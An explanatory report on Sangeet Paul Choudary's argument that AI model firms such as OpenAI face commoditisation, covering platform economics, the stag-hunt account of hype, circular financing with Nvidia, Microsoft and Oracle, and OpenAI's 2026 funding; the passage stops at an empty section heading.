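# Sangeet Paul Choudary on the platform strategies of OpenAI and other AI model firms

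## Choudary's work and the platform economics behind it

Sangeet Paul Choudary is a writer and adviser on business strategy who studies how technology shifts power between firms. His main claim about OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is that selling AI models puts it in a weak position because rival models are becoming interchangeable. According to a summary of his view by the interview podcast Keen On America, OpenAI therefore has to win control of the software and relationships through which companies get their work done, which are closer to the customer.

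Foundation models are large AI models that a company trains on broad data and that other people can adapt to many tasks. Model firms, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, develop these models and sell access to them. They sell much of that access through an API, an interface that lets a developer's software call the model, usually for a fee per use. Choudary wrote about the economics of online marketplaces and app stores before he turned to model firms, and he analyzes model firms in the same terms.

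### The books and the newsletter

Choudary made his name with *Platform Revolution* (2016), which he wrote with two academics, Geoffrey Parker, then at Tulane University, and Marshall Van Alstyne of Boston University. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Platforms and the New Rules of Strategy* (2016), the three also published a related article in the April 2016 *Harvard Business Review*. Choudary was the practitioner among them and ran an advisory firm, Platform Thinking Labs. He is now also a senior fellow at Berkeley's Haas School of Business. His books have sold more than half a million copies, according to the BCG Henderson Institute, the research arm of the Boston Consulting Group. According to CXOTalk's *Why AI Works, But Your Strategy Doesn't*, he has advised chief executives at over 40 Fortune 500 companies. That is probably why his writing tends to treat OpenAI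 as a supplier to other businesses.

Since late 2024 AI has dominated Choudary's newsletter, *Platforms, AI, and the Economics of BigTech*. Many of the essays draw on his book *Reshuffle: Who Wins When AI Restacks the Knowledge Economy* (2025), which won that year's strategy award from Thinkers50, a ranking of management thinkers. After a break of several months, he resumed the newsletter on 31 May 2026 to launch an interactive companion to the book, and he has since mentioned an updated edition planned for later in the year.

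### From pipeline to platform

In *Platform Revolution*, Parker, Van Alstyne and Choudary use "pipeline" to mean a business that makes a product at one end and delivers it to a buyer at the other. They define a platform as a business based on "enabling value-creating interactions between external producers and consumers", with an owner that supplies the infrastructure and sets the rules. The key difference is that a platform's producers are outside the company. In *The Platform Manifesto*, Choudary (2015) gave the example of Uber, a taxi company that owns no vehicles.

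Suppose a firm sells a writing assistant for $20 a month. Its engineers build the grammar checker and the summariser, it buys text generation from a model firm through an API, and subscribers pay for the finished product. This business is a pipeline, however advanced its AI is. Every new feature costs the firm money, and a lawyer who wants a citation checker has to wait until the firm decides that enough lawyers want one.

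Now the firm lets outside developers sell add-ons inside the assistant. One builds the citation checker, and another builds a screenplay formatter that the firm would never have thought worth making. The firm takes 20% of each sale, screens the add-ons and decides which ones subscribers see first. It has become a platform, and it earns money on products it did not make. Parker and his co-authors argued that platforms outgrow pipelines because they remove gatekeepers, and here nobody at the firm has to guess what screenwriters need. The firm is still a gatekeeper, though, because it writes the rules and can change them.

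By the 2016 definition, a model firm's API is closer to a pipeline than a platform, even though outside developers build with it. The writing firm buys generated text as a bakery buys flour, then finds its own customers. The model firm plays no part in finding them and may not know who they are. The book predates the API business, so the application to OpenAI is this report's own. The distinction explains why thousands of developers can use a model without giving its maker the kind of power that Uber or Amazon has.

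### Network effects, lock-in, multihoming and commoditisation

A platform's power comes largely from cross-side network effects, in which more users attract more developers and vice versa. Suppose the citation checker costs $60,000 to build, one subscriber in a hundred buys it, and it sells for $5 a month. After the platform's 20% cut, the developer earns 48 cents a year for every subscriber the assistant has. With 10,000 subscribers that comes to $4,800, and nobody builds the checker. With 125,000 the developer recovers the cost within a year. Once the checker exists, lawyers have a new reason to subscribe, and the larger audience makes the next add-on worth building. When a platform has too few users, developers wait for more users and users wait for more add-ons, which is why new platforms so often fail.

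Lock-in is a customer's or developer's dependence on a supplier because leaving costs too much. Suppose a company with 200 staff pays $48,000 a year for the assistant, and a rival offers the same thing for $12,000 a year less. The company has stored its house style and templates in the assistant and trained people to use it, so moving would cost $40,000. Switching would take more than three years to pay off, so the company stays, and the firm can keep charging more than its rival. *Up the Stack*, a paper by other writers on the economics of AI labs, lists deliberately creating such switching costs among the labs' most likely routes to lasting profit.

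Multihoming weakens that hold. The company might pay for two assistants at once, or the developer of the citation checker might sell it inside both. Neither then depends on one owner's rules or prices, and the developer's work no longer gives subscribers a reason to prefer one assistant over the other. *Contested Ground* (2025), a paper on competition in generative AI, describes business buyers as already dealing with several AI providers at once, probably because they learned to fear lock-in from earlier software purchases.

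Commoditisation makes rival products interchangeable, so that they compete on price. If five assistants write equally good letters and each costs $8 a month to run, competition pushes the $20 subscription down towards $8. The same can happen to the models behind the assistants. When several model firms supply text that readers cannot tell apart, the writing firm can send its requests to the cheapest, and its subscribers may never notice. Commoditised models therefore hurt the model firms but help the writing firm, whose costs fall while it keeps its customers. Choudary's view of OpenAI depends on this difference.

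### The coordination thesis of *Reshuffle*

Choudary thinks AI's larger effect on work is on how people and firms fit their work together, though most discussion is about which tasks a machine can take over or speed up. He explained why in The OSVerse's *How AI Will Reshape the Knowledge Economy*, a mid-2026 interview with the investor Jim O'Shaughnessy. Predictive AI lowered the cost of prediction, and generative AI that of producing text, images and code. He argued that people overlook the cost of translating between trades, departments and software systems that describe the same thing in different ways. A model trained on the world's knowledge can translate between domains, which once required firms to pay for custom-built connections.

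Ten incompatible programs need up to 45 separate connections to exchange files with one another. A common standard cuts this to ten, one per program, but somebody has to get everyone to adopt it. Choudary says this has happened in two ways. The parties can agree on a standard, as railways, truckers and shipping lines did on the dimensions of the container. Or an intermediary can grow large enough to impose its own format, as he says Amazon and Facebook did with the help of venture capital. AI adds a third way, which he calls "coordination without consensus", in which everyone keeps their own format and the AI translates between them.

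His example is construction. Autodesk and Bentley sell design software with different file formats, and the builders downstream use still other tools. The new AI companies in this industry, he told The OSVerse, offer a single view of the whole project, whatever format each team works in, rather than trying to produce designs faster than Autodesk. Once enough customers make their decisions through that view, he said, the newcomer will want to dictate terms to the makers of the design software. His thesis therefore implies that powerful intermediaries will remain, but that different companies will fill the role.

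The argument also applies inside companies. *4 GenAI Lessons from Sangeet Choudary's Book Reshuffle* explains that organisations coordinate through meetings, phone calls and reports, and that AI changes this work too. Speeding up individual tasks can even make things worse. If the writing assistant cuts the drafting of a contract from three days to an hour but legal review still takes a week, drafts pile up in the lawyers' queue.

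Choudary advises chief executives to "follow the scarcity", since firms can compete only on what remains scarce. If every writing assistant can rent an equally good model, good prose is no longer scarce. Coordination still is, because the contract has to pass between a sales team, two sets of lawyers and a finance department, all with their own software. An assistant that tracks which clause finance approved and which version the customer has seen is much harder to drop than one that writes slightly better sentences. Its owner can also replace the underlying model, so on this reasoning, controlling which model is used matters more than having the best one.

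Choudary (2025) had made a similar case about data in *The 'data moats' fallacy*. He argued that Blockbuster lost to Netflix in DVD rental, even after dropping late fees and starting to post discs, because Netflix used its customers' queues of wanted films to move stock around the whole country, while Blockbuster could rent out only what the local shop had on its shelves. Rivals could obtain similar data, but they could not rebuild their business around it. Applied to foundation models instead of data, this argument is close to his view of OpenAI, though applying it that way is an inference from the essay.

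Choudary supports his thesis more with cases and historical analogies than with measurements. He has said he relied on analogies deliberately, because examples from the AI of 2025 would soon be out of date. In the interview, he names no start-up and gives no adoption figure for his construction example, so its second stage, in which the translator starts to dictate terms, is a forecast. Also, if AI makes it easy to translate out of Autodesk's format, it should also make it easy to translate out of the newcomer's. The newcomer might then gain control over coordination more easily than Amazon did, but also lose it more easily. A customer could, for example, use AI to move its templates and approval records from the writing assistant to a competitor.

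The thesis also does not rule out a model firm as the coordinator, and Choudary's own account of design software comes close to describing one in that role. He argues that Figma beat Adobe because it organised design around reusable elements in a shared library while Adobe still organised it around the file, and that Anthropic can now infer connections between elements in ways Figma cannot easily match. In the same interview he became wary of the word "layer", which he had used in earlier accounts of the AI industry. He said that advantage increasingly lies in the couplings between layers, as when an electric car maker improves battery, charger and charging network together. This seems to leave more room for a firm that owns both a model and the software around it than his starker warnings about OpenAI do.

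### Where he discusses the model firms

Choudary's remarks on OpenAI and its rivals are scattered. The newsletter essays are in his own words, but some of the sharpest lines come from podcast hosts' summaries of what he said.

- 19 November 2024: in *Chegg, ChatGPT, and the changing nature of change*, Choudary pairs OpenAI's chatbot with the homework-help company Chegg in an essay on how change itself is changing.
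- 30 March 2025: *AI and the strategic value of hype* treats the predictions of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a way of getting other parties to move together.
- Autumn 2025: the interview with Keen On America is the source of the warning that OpenAI could become "the Cisco of this revolution", after the company that sold networking equipment to the early internet.
- Late 2025 or after: on the podcast Redefining AI he calls intelligence benchmarks, with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the example, the wrong lens for judging AI.
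- 11 January 2026: in *US vs China: How to win the wrong AI race*, Choudary argues that China is playing a different game from the United States.
- Mid-2026: he tells The OSVerse that American model firms expect to earn their money from the model itself, while Chinese ones want models cheap so that they can earn it elsewhere.

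## Why he thinks selling access to models is a weak position

Choudary made his most direct forecast about OpenAI in an interview with Keen On America in autumn 2025. The podcast's published summary, which is in the host's words, divides the AI industry into three layers, with model firms in the middle. Infrastructure firms such as Nvidia supply the chips, and companies such as Microsoft and Google own the workflow layer, where business customers use AI. Choudary expects power to gather in the chip and workflow layers. He thinks the models are already becoming interchangeable.

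His wider framework suggests how this would hurt a model firm. The firm pays a lot for chips, its main input, because the supplier has few serious rivals, and it cannot pass the cost on because its customers can get similar models elsewhere. Microsoft, like the firm with the writing assistant, can change models and keep its own customers.

According to the summary, OpenAI risks becoming "the Cisco of this revolution" unless it moves up to the workflow layer. The firms in a weak position are those with little to sell except access to a model. The forecast can't be that every model maker will lose, since Google makes models too.

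### The economics of interchangeable models

In *Up the Stack*, Arvind Narayanan and Akash Kapur make a similar case about the model layer and explain it with the Bertrand paradox. Economists call it a paradox because two firms selling identical products are enough to remove all the profit. Suppose two model firms each charge the writing firm $10 for text that costs them $2 to generate. Either can win the whole account by charging $9. The other can then charge $8, and the cuts stop only near $2, where neither firm recovers what it spent on training its model.

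In most industries, brands, distance or the trouble of switching limit price competition. Narayanan and Kapur argue that model firms have unusually little of this protection. At least three companies keep producing models of similar quality, and hundreds of public benchmarks let buyers see how similar they are. The companies face similar costs, and each can serve the whole market. If they tried to keep prices high together, makers of slightly weaker models would undercut them.

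Selling more would not make up for thin margins. The two writers use an estimate that investors will put $4–8 trillion into AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. To earn that back in five years, an industry with a 5% profit margin would need revenue of $16–32 trillion a year. The upper figure is about a quarter of today's world output.

They differ from Choudary on timing. They regard the present market as a transition and expect the full squeeze only when ever-larger training runs stop producing better models. Until then, a model firm that gets a few months ahead can charge for its lead, but it has to spend much of the money on the next training run to stay ahead.

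### Why data and speed offer little protection

Learning from its users' conversations may not keep a model firm ahead of its rivals. Choudary's essay on data moats, which is about data-rich businesses in general, gives three reasons to doubt such an advantage. Rivals can often use other data instead, each extra batch usually adds less than the one before, and competitors can copy the features the data makes possible. If a model has already learned from ten million business letters, for example, another million will barely improve its writing, and a rival can buy or commission letters of its own.

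Others had reached this view earlier. Casado and Lauten (2019), in *The Empty Promise of Data Moats*, wondered whether any practical evidence showed that business software start-ups benefit from data network effects, in which using a product generates data that improves it and attracts more use. *Contested Ground* found that the strong data feedback loops of search and social media seem largely absent from generative AI. Truth on the Market's *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* (2026) also argues that data alone does not keep competitors out, as part of a case against early regulation.

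Choudary's essay leaves model firms one way to build a stronger position. He argues that data gives a lasting advantage when a company builds its operations around it, because better forecasts make the service more reliable, which brings in more customers and more data. A model firm could do this with a programming agent by tracking which of the agent's changes to a program passed their tests and training the next version on the results. *Up the Stack* says businesses have so far been wary of letting AI companies train on their data, but that a single willing customer in each industry could start this cycle.

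Choudary is just as doubtful about selling speed. In *Don't sell shovels, sell treasure maps*, Choudary (2025) argues that selling shovels, often said to be the safest business in a gold rush, is a bad strategy for companies that sell AI to businesses. Most of them offer tools that do familiar tasks faster. Their customers' competitors can buy the same tools, so nobody gains a lasting advantage and the vendors end up competing on price. He recommends selling "treasure maps" instead, tools that show a company what it should be doing differently.

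One of his examples is the barcode. In the 1980s Kmart used barcodes to speed up its checkouts. Walmart used the scans to see what was selling, where and when, and began to decide for itself what to stock instead of relying on manufacturers' advice. Both retailers had the same technology, but only Walmart gained power over its suppliers. Choudary argues that vendors who help a customer make this kind of change are hard to remove, because every decision adds to their tool's record of how that company works.

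The essay does not name OpenAI, but an API closely fits his description of a shovel. The model firm sells the same service to every competitor in an industry and leaves each of them to work out how to use it. A few months later he picked Nvidia as a winner, even though it is the AI industry's best-known seller of shovels. His advice to "follow the scarcity" explains the choice better than the gold-rush metaphor does. Nvidia can charge a great deal because few companies can make a tool as good as its own, and a model firm that got far enough ahead could do the same.

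### The Cisco comparison

In March 2000 Cisco was briefly the most valuable company in the world. By October 2002 its shares had lost more than 80% of their value, and they did not regain their 2000 peak until December 2025. The business recovered much sooner than the shares. Cisco lost about $1 billion in its 2001 financial year, when it wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory, but it returned to profit the next year and was earning over $7 billion a year by 2007.

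The comparison with Cisco would work as a warning to investors in any company with a very high valuation. It works less well as a forecast of commoditisation, because Cisco went on selling equipment at a good profit while the price of carrying data collapsed. *Up the Stack* says that telecom capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years during the boom of the late 1990s, prices crashed and about $2 trillion of market value disappeared. The telecom companies then tried hard to become more than "dumb pipes" and failed, while the companies that built applications on their networks grew into today's technology giants. A model firm that sells generated text by volume looks more like those carriers than like Cisco.

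Cisco's place in the supply chain was closer to Nvidia's than to OpenAI's. It sold equipment to companies that were building capacity ahead of demand, and its sales fell when they stopped. The comparison fits OpenAI only loosely, in that Cisco supplied something essential to the internet while companies closer to the customer, such as Google and Amazon, became far larger.

The history also gives reason to doubt Choudary's faith in infrastructure. Narayanan and Kapur studied six capital-intensive industries, including railways, electricity and aviation, and found that the companies that built infrastructure rarely kept much of the value it created. Chip manufacturing was one of two partial exceptions, because the Taiwanese firm TSMC came close to a monopoly in the most advanced chips. Nvidia could also lose its strong position if its customers found a good substitute for its chips.

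### What developers gain and give up

A case study from Trinity College Dublin, *Generative AI Platforms as Institutional Catalysts of Digital Entrepreneurship*, describes developers as deeply dependent on the firms whose models they rent, although they should have little to fear from a supplier if models are interchangeable. If the writing firm loses access to its model, it keeps its customers but its product stops writing, whereas an app that Apple removes from its store still works but loses its route to customers. The model firm also sets the price, limits how many requests a developer can send, forbids some uses and decides when to retire a model.

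How much this matters depends on what it costs to switch suppliers. Suppose the writing firm pays its model firm $6 a month for each of its 125,000 subscribers, or $750,000 a month. Switching to a rival that offers similar text for 20% less would save $150,000 a month. The engineers would have little code to change, because model firms' APIs work in similar ways and routing software can send the same request to any of several suppliers. But they would have to check that the new model follows the firm's instructions as well as the old one did. If that takes $300,000 of staff time, the savings would cover it in two months.

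Switching costs more the more the firm has built around one supplier. It may have trained the old model further on its own examples, and designed tests, monitoring tools and stored context around that model's behavior. Its corporate customers may have approved the old supplier's safety documents and want to review the new one's. If the total is $1.8 million, the firm needs a year of savings to recover it, and by then the old supplier may have cut its price. The Trinity study calls these costs "switching and compliance debt". A developer can limit them with an abstraction layer, a standard interface of its own through which its software calls whichever model it rents.

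A supplier can also become a competitor. In 2023 many start-ups sold tools that let people ask questions about a document, often using OpenAI's technology. That October, OpenAI let its own users do this directly, which threatened these start-ups, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT Store Is Not the End of Thin-Wrapper GPT Startups*. Switching to another model would not have saved them, because OpenAI was now competing for their customers. In Choudary's terms, OpenAI was moving up towards the workflow layer at the expense of the developers it supplied.

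The Trinity researchers followed OpenAI's ecosystem from 2020 to 2025. They combined archival documents, a reconstruction of events and sentiment analysis, which classifies texts as favourable or hostile. They used this evidence to develop a tentative theory, and concluded that OpenAI helped new companies by giving them infrastructure, making advanced capabilities easier to build with, helping them look legitimate to customers and organising the wider ecosystem.

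The same help made the companies more dependent on their suppliers, which the study calls the enablement–dependence paradox. For example, a start-up that adopts its supplier's safety tools may win corporate customers sooner, but it also fits its records and procedures to that supplier's rules. However, the study by definition covers only ventures that cannot practically switch suppliers, so it cannot show how common such dependence is. It excludes, for instance, a developer who already spreads requests across three suppliers.

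The study's main example of the danger is the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew older models from ChatGPT. *Up the Stack* describes how enthusiasm turned into crisis, and treats the removal of choice as a form of control. That control had limits, because users protested until OpenAI brought back one of the old models, GPT-4o. The study attributes the protest to people's attachment to the model's tone and "personality". This is some evidence against commoditisation, at least among consumers, because people who saw models as interchangeable would be unlikely to campaign for an old one.

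### The case that a few firms will dominate

Some economists expect a few firms to control the market. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj distinguish between a firm's ability to control the knowledge behind its innovations (appropriability) and its control over complementary assets, the specialised infrastructure and capabilities that a competitor needs to enter the market. Rivals might learn a model firm's training methods within months and still lack the data centres to use them. In an earlier draft, Azoulay and colleagues argued that tight control over complementary assets would probably concentrate the market.

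Training costs can also cause a commoditised market to become concentrated. Suppose a competitive model costs $5 billion a year to keep up to date, and all customters together pay $12 billion a year more than it costs to run the models. Two firms splitting the market equally would each have $6 billion to cover the $5 billion. Five firms would have only $2.4 billion each, so some would have to leave the market. A price war would shrink the $12 billion and drive out more of them, after which the survivors might be able to raise prices again.

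This argument overlaps with Choudary's, since he also thinks that power comes from scarce assets. OpenAI's position depends on who owns those assets. Google has its own data centres and office software, while independent model firms often rent computing capacity from companies they compete with. *Contested Ground* found the industry more concentrated upstream, towards chips and computing power, than downstream. Concentration does not guarantee a good profit. Airlines need enormous capital, yet their net margins are typically 2–4%, according to *Up the Stack*.

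### Prices and revenue in 2026

Model firms charge by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word, and *Up the Stack* reports that token prices have fallen rapidly. Falling prices alone do not show commoditisation, because greater efficiency has also made tokens cheaper to produce. If the price of some quantity of text falls from $10 to $4 while its cost falls from $5 to $1, the seller's margin rises from 50% to 75%. Customers may also use many more tokens when prices fall.

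Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put a firmer limit on what model firms can charge. The best are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed models, but Narayanan and Kapur argue that they are good enough for a growing share of uses. The writing firm could probably use one for routine letters, while a company that needs an agent to repair complicated software may gladly pay for the best model. Narayanan and Kapur cite Nathan Lambert's forecast that the market will split along these lines, and that the leading labs will let their API businesses decay to protect more profitable products.

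Anthropic is a difficult case for Choudary's argument, because in early 2026 it still earned most of its revenue through its API. NFX, a venture capital firm, says Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $14 billion in January to more than $47 billion in May, mostly because of demand from businesses. Customers would have had little reason to spend so much if they saw its models as interchangeable with cheaper ones.

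Anthropic's profits are harder to judge. Narayanan and Kapur think that neither its first profitable quarter nor reports of the leading labs burning through cash are a good guide to the long run. The research firm SemiAnalysis has argued that scarce computing power will keep the labs' gross margins high, but Narayanan and Kapur expect the scarcity to pass. While it lasts, it may also raise costs for labs that rent computing power, so much of the gain could go to the owners of chips and data centres, as Choudary's forecast about infrastructure suggests.

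Some of Anthropic's growth came from products built on top of its models, such as its programming agent Claude Code. OpenAI relies even more on such products, and *Up the Stack* says ChatGPT has long brought in most of the company's revenue. Choudary's warning about selling access to models therefore applies directly to the smaller part of OpenAI's business. These products still face competition, however. Much of the data workplace agents need is in established business software such as Salesforce and SAP, and Microsoft can add its AI assistant to office software customers already pay for.

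## How hype helps OpenAI gather partners and capital

In *AI and the strategic value of hype*, Choudary begins by asking what a company can do when its moats, the investor Warren Buffett's term for advantages that keep competitors out, stop working. If rivals can match OpenAI's models, its suppliers and investors need another reason to commit billions of dollars to it years in advance. Choudary argues that Sam Altman gives them one by telling a story about the future that they can all act on.

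Choudary thinks coordination now limits new technologies more than invention does. An AI data centre needs chips, power, buildings, loans and customers, and each supplier hesitates to pay for its part until the others commit. Governments used to solve such problems with standards, funding and predictable rules. Choudary argues that they now often have fewer resources than the companies involved, and that a persuasive story can partly replace their help. He calls hype a "functional substitute" for formal coordination.

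### The stag hunt

Choudary explains how hype helps OpenAI gather partners and capital with the stag hunt, a standard example in game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. He gives no numbers, so suppose a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a rabbit is worth 1, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0. If the partner joins with probability p, hunting the stag is worth 4p on average, which is more than the rabbit is worth when p is above 1/4.

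Extra partners make hunting the stag much riskier. Suppose a model firm, a chip maker, a data-centre builder and a lender must all take part. Each has three partners, and if each partner independently joins with probability p, all three join with probability p³. Hunting the stag is now the better choice only if 4p³ is more than 1, so each partner must be at least 63% likely to join. With ten partners, the figure is 87%. A project can therefore fail even though everyone wants it and thinks each of the others will probably join.

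Suppose each of the four firms thinks any other firm has a 50% chance of joining. The chance that all three others join is then 0.125, so hunting the stag is worth 4 × 0.125, or 0.5, and all four go after rabbits. The head of the model firm then announces a huge building programme, and everyone's estimate rises to 70%. The stag is now worth 4 × 0.343, or about 1.4, so all four join and each gets 4. The announcement changed only what the firms expected of one another. It had to be public because the builder needs to know that the lender has heard it too.

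A story can also change what people think the stag is worth. Altman's boldest predictions are this kind of story, because they are about what AI will achieve. If he convinces the four firms that the stag is worth 8 each, they need only a 50% chance that each partner will join. But if it turns out to be worth 0.5 each, they would all have done better hunting rabbits, however well they coordinated. The stag hunt shows how a story can help partners reach a prize that exists, but not whether the prize is as big as Altman promises.

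### What hype does and who pays for it

Coordination is one of four economic effects that Choudary attributes to hype. Another is "temporal arbitrage", in which attention grows faster than results, so a company can raise money before anyone can check its claims. Hype also shifts risk, because early movers attract other people's investment without bearing the full cost of failure, which often falls on later entrants. Finally, Choudary calls hype a "productive fiction" that can come true if enough partners build what it promises, though the whole effort can collapse if they stop believing too soon.

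Choudary calls Altman's predictions "delusional" but still counts them as a way of getting fragmented industries to move together. By talking about curing cancer and competing with China, Altman presents investment in AI as a moral matter. Once enough companies have joined, the rest may feel foolish for staying out. But Choudary says such hype also creates "an army of critics" who end up discrediting even the work that succeeds.

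Choudary distinguishes hype that builds an ecosystem from hype used to cash out. A founder building an ecosystem may promise too much but still works toward what was promised. An opportunist takes the money and leaves before the story collapses, which makes people trust the next founder less. He admits that many start-ups begin by building and end by cashing out.

This distinction is hard for partners to apply because it depends on motives and outcomes they can't see when deciding whether to join. Share sales are easier to observe, but in OpenAI's case they are inconclusive. Its current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, while the company kept committing money to data centres.

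### Florence and Tesla

Choudary's main historical example is Renaissance Florence, which he describes as rich, militarily weak and "never attacked". The Medici family paid for art and scholarship that presented the city as the heir to ancient Rome. According to Choudary, this image made attacking the city look barbaric, so Florence did not need a moat.

But the armies of Emperor Charles V and Pope Clement VII besieged Florence from October 1529 until it surrendered in August 1530. Clement was a Medici, the family that Choudary credits with protecting Florence through art, and he wanted to restore his family to power after the Florentines expelled it in 1527. The city had prepared by strengthening its walls, and Michelangelo directed the work.

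The besiegers did not sack the city after it surrendered, so a weaker version of the claim might be true. But Clement had a practical reason to spare the city, because his family was about to rule it. And Charles's troops had sacked Rome in 1527, even though Rome had more right than Florence to the heritage of ancient Rome.

Tesla is a better example. The US government supported the Combined Charging System (CCS), a charging standard for electric cars, and set aside billions of dollars for chargers that used it. But by 2023, nearly every major carmaker planned to switch to Tesla's connector. Choudary credits both Tesla's large, reliable charging network and its story about a global energy revolution.

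The timing suggests that the chargers mattered more than the story. Tesla had told its story for over a decade while its rivals stayed with CCS. In November 2022 it published the design of its connector so that other companies could use it. Ford announced its switch the following May and General Motors in June, and each deal promised drivers access to about 12,000 Tesla fast chargers. A carmaker would have wanted that access even if it had no interest in an energy revolution. The main federal charging programme offered little competition at the time, since its first station didn't open until December 2023.

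Tesla told much the same story in Europe, but its connector lost there to a version of CCS, which European Union rules required public fast chargers to support. Tesla fitted that connector to the Model 3 cars it began delivering in Europe in 2019. The story may have helped earlier by making it easier for Tesla to raise money for its chargers. That would still matter for OpenAI, which also needs investors to pay for equipment long before it earns a return.

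### The deals with Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle

Choudary sounded harsher by autumn 2025, at least in Keen On America's summary. In the host's words, hype was a deliberate way to attract capital while distracting from a lack of short-term business results. The summary also says "circular deals" between OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle were propping up valuations.

In a circular deal, a supplier helps pay for its own sales. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in OpenAI, OpenAI uses the money to rent computers from Oracle, and Oracle spends $7 billion of it on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has $7 billion of new sales and Oracle has a bigger cloud business, although no outside customer has paid for anything. Investors who value companies by their growth may then pay more for all three.

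Microsoft also both invests in OpenAI and sells to it. By November 2026, it had invested in at least four of OpenAI's funding rounds, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. One was a $122 billion round in March 2026, which Nvidia and Amazon also joined. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

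Nvidia's plans for OpenAI tended to shrink between the first report and the signed contract. In September 2025, Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion. By the following February, its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, was calling this "never a commitment", according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026). Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) reported that the letter led to a $30 billion stake. In July 2026, Constantin's *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (2026) described talks about a $250 billion guarantee for a campus in Ohio, plus $350 billion in chip financing. The guarantee Nvidia signed in August covers up to $105 billion.

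Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, explains how the guarantee works. The developer SB Energy will build and own the campus, and OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease. If OpenAI defaults or becomes insolvent, SB Energy must first look for another tenant at the same rent and then try to sell. Nvidia pays only the remaining shortfall. For example, if Nvidia had guaranteed a building's value at $10 billion and the building sold for $7 billion, it would owe $3 billion. OpenAI has promised to repay Nvidia but may be unable to after a default.

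In the stag hunt, a guarantee like this raises the payoff of a hunter whose partners don't appear. If that payoff rises from 0 to 0.6, each of three partners needs to be only 49% likely to join instead of 63%, and nobody has to believe a more exciting story. SB Energy's lenders presumably wanted this protection because OpenAI's promises were not enough for them. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to provide it, since it became the only chip supplier for the first half of the site and received a stake in SB Energy. At this scale, contracts seem to provide much of the coordination that Choudary attributes to hype.

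His point about shifting risk has stronger support. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the US Federal Reserve examined data centre financing in November 2026 and found that seven large technology firms have more than $3 trillion of commitments they do not record as debt. These commitments include guarantees, leases that have not started, and contracts that require payment even for unused capacity. Developers borrow against such leases. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of that debt. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that selloffs could be worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides."

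The $3 trillion is a maximum, not a forecast of losses, and much of it is unrelated to OpenAI. Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). That is only mildly reassuring, because the guarantees take effect gradually as builders complete the projects.

### The correction and the smaller funding round

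The Keen On America summary also says Choudary called a market correction "long overdue", but it doesn't give a date or size for the fall. A share sale had valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025. A year later investors were investing at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so anyone who stayed out because of his warning missed a large paper gain.

In September 2026, however, OpenAI wanted a valuation of $1.5 trillion, but investors offered $1.2 trillion, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*. By the end of October it had cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to about $20 billion. Some investors had reduced their commitments as AI stocks fell, according to a *Financial Times* report that Dina (2026) summarises in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*. The Nasdaq index was then 7.8% below its record of 6 October.

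The round went ahead in November. OpenAI received the first $11 billion, with SoftBank and the Emirati fund MGX among the investors, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). On 12 November CNBC put the total at $15 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Investors had become more cautious, but they were still paying about 25 times OpenAI's annualised revenue. The plan also lets wealthy individuals buy in later at the same valuation. If that valuation proves too high, they will be among the late entrants who, in Choudary's account, bear the losses.

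### The case that the demand is real

Large advance commitments are not necessarily hype. Data centres take years to build, so a company that expects to need one must sign a contract before it has the revenue, and the builder needs that contract to borrow. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of September 2026, 77% more than a year earlier, and Deutscher adds that its sales to businesses more than doubled. Most of those business customers are neither suppliers to OpenAI nor investors in it.

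The deals have also produced working data centres. Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, was nearly complete in November, and OpenAI had already trained a leading model there. Oracle announced that it had all the money it needed for its OpenAI contract, including loans from its suppliers (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). That shows Oracle can pay for construction, but not that OpenAI will be able to pay Oracle.

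*Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (Scott, 2026) reports that OpenAI's contract with Oracle is worth $300 billion over five years. That averages $60 billion a year, more than all of OpenAI's current revenue, and Oracle is only one supplier. OpenAI's commitments for chips and data centres came to more than $665 billion in July. If its revenue grew by another 77% in each of the next two years, it would reach about $157 billion, leaving almost $100 billion after OpenAI paid Oracle. If revenue grew by 25% a year instead, it would reach $78 billion, leaving only $18 billion for staff and every other supplier.

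Companies can overcommit even when demand is real. In the 1990s, internet traffic was growing fast, but telecom companies built for even faster growth. Some equipment makers, including Lucent, had lent customers the money to buy their products and lost heavily when those customers failed. The Chinese financial journalist 樊 (2026) reports in *美联储重磅报告* that the Fed thinks investment in data centres may soon outpace that boom, and that strong cash flow reduced large cloud companies' need to borrow, at least until 2026. Microsoft and Amazon could absorb a bad year more easily than OpenAI, which still depends on outside investors.

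OpenAI's revenue seems to depend more on its products than on Altman's predictions. Its president, Greg Brockman, said business slowed in the first half of 2026 and sped up after the company released a new model in June, helped by its coding tools and ChatGPT Work application.

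## Whether ChatGPT can become a platform

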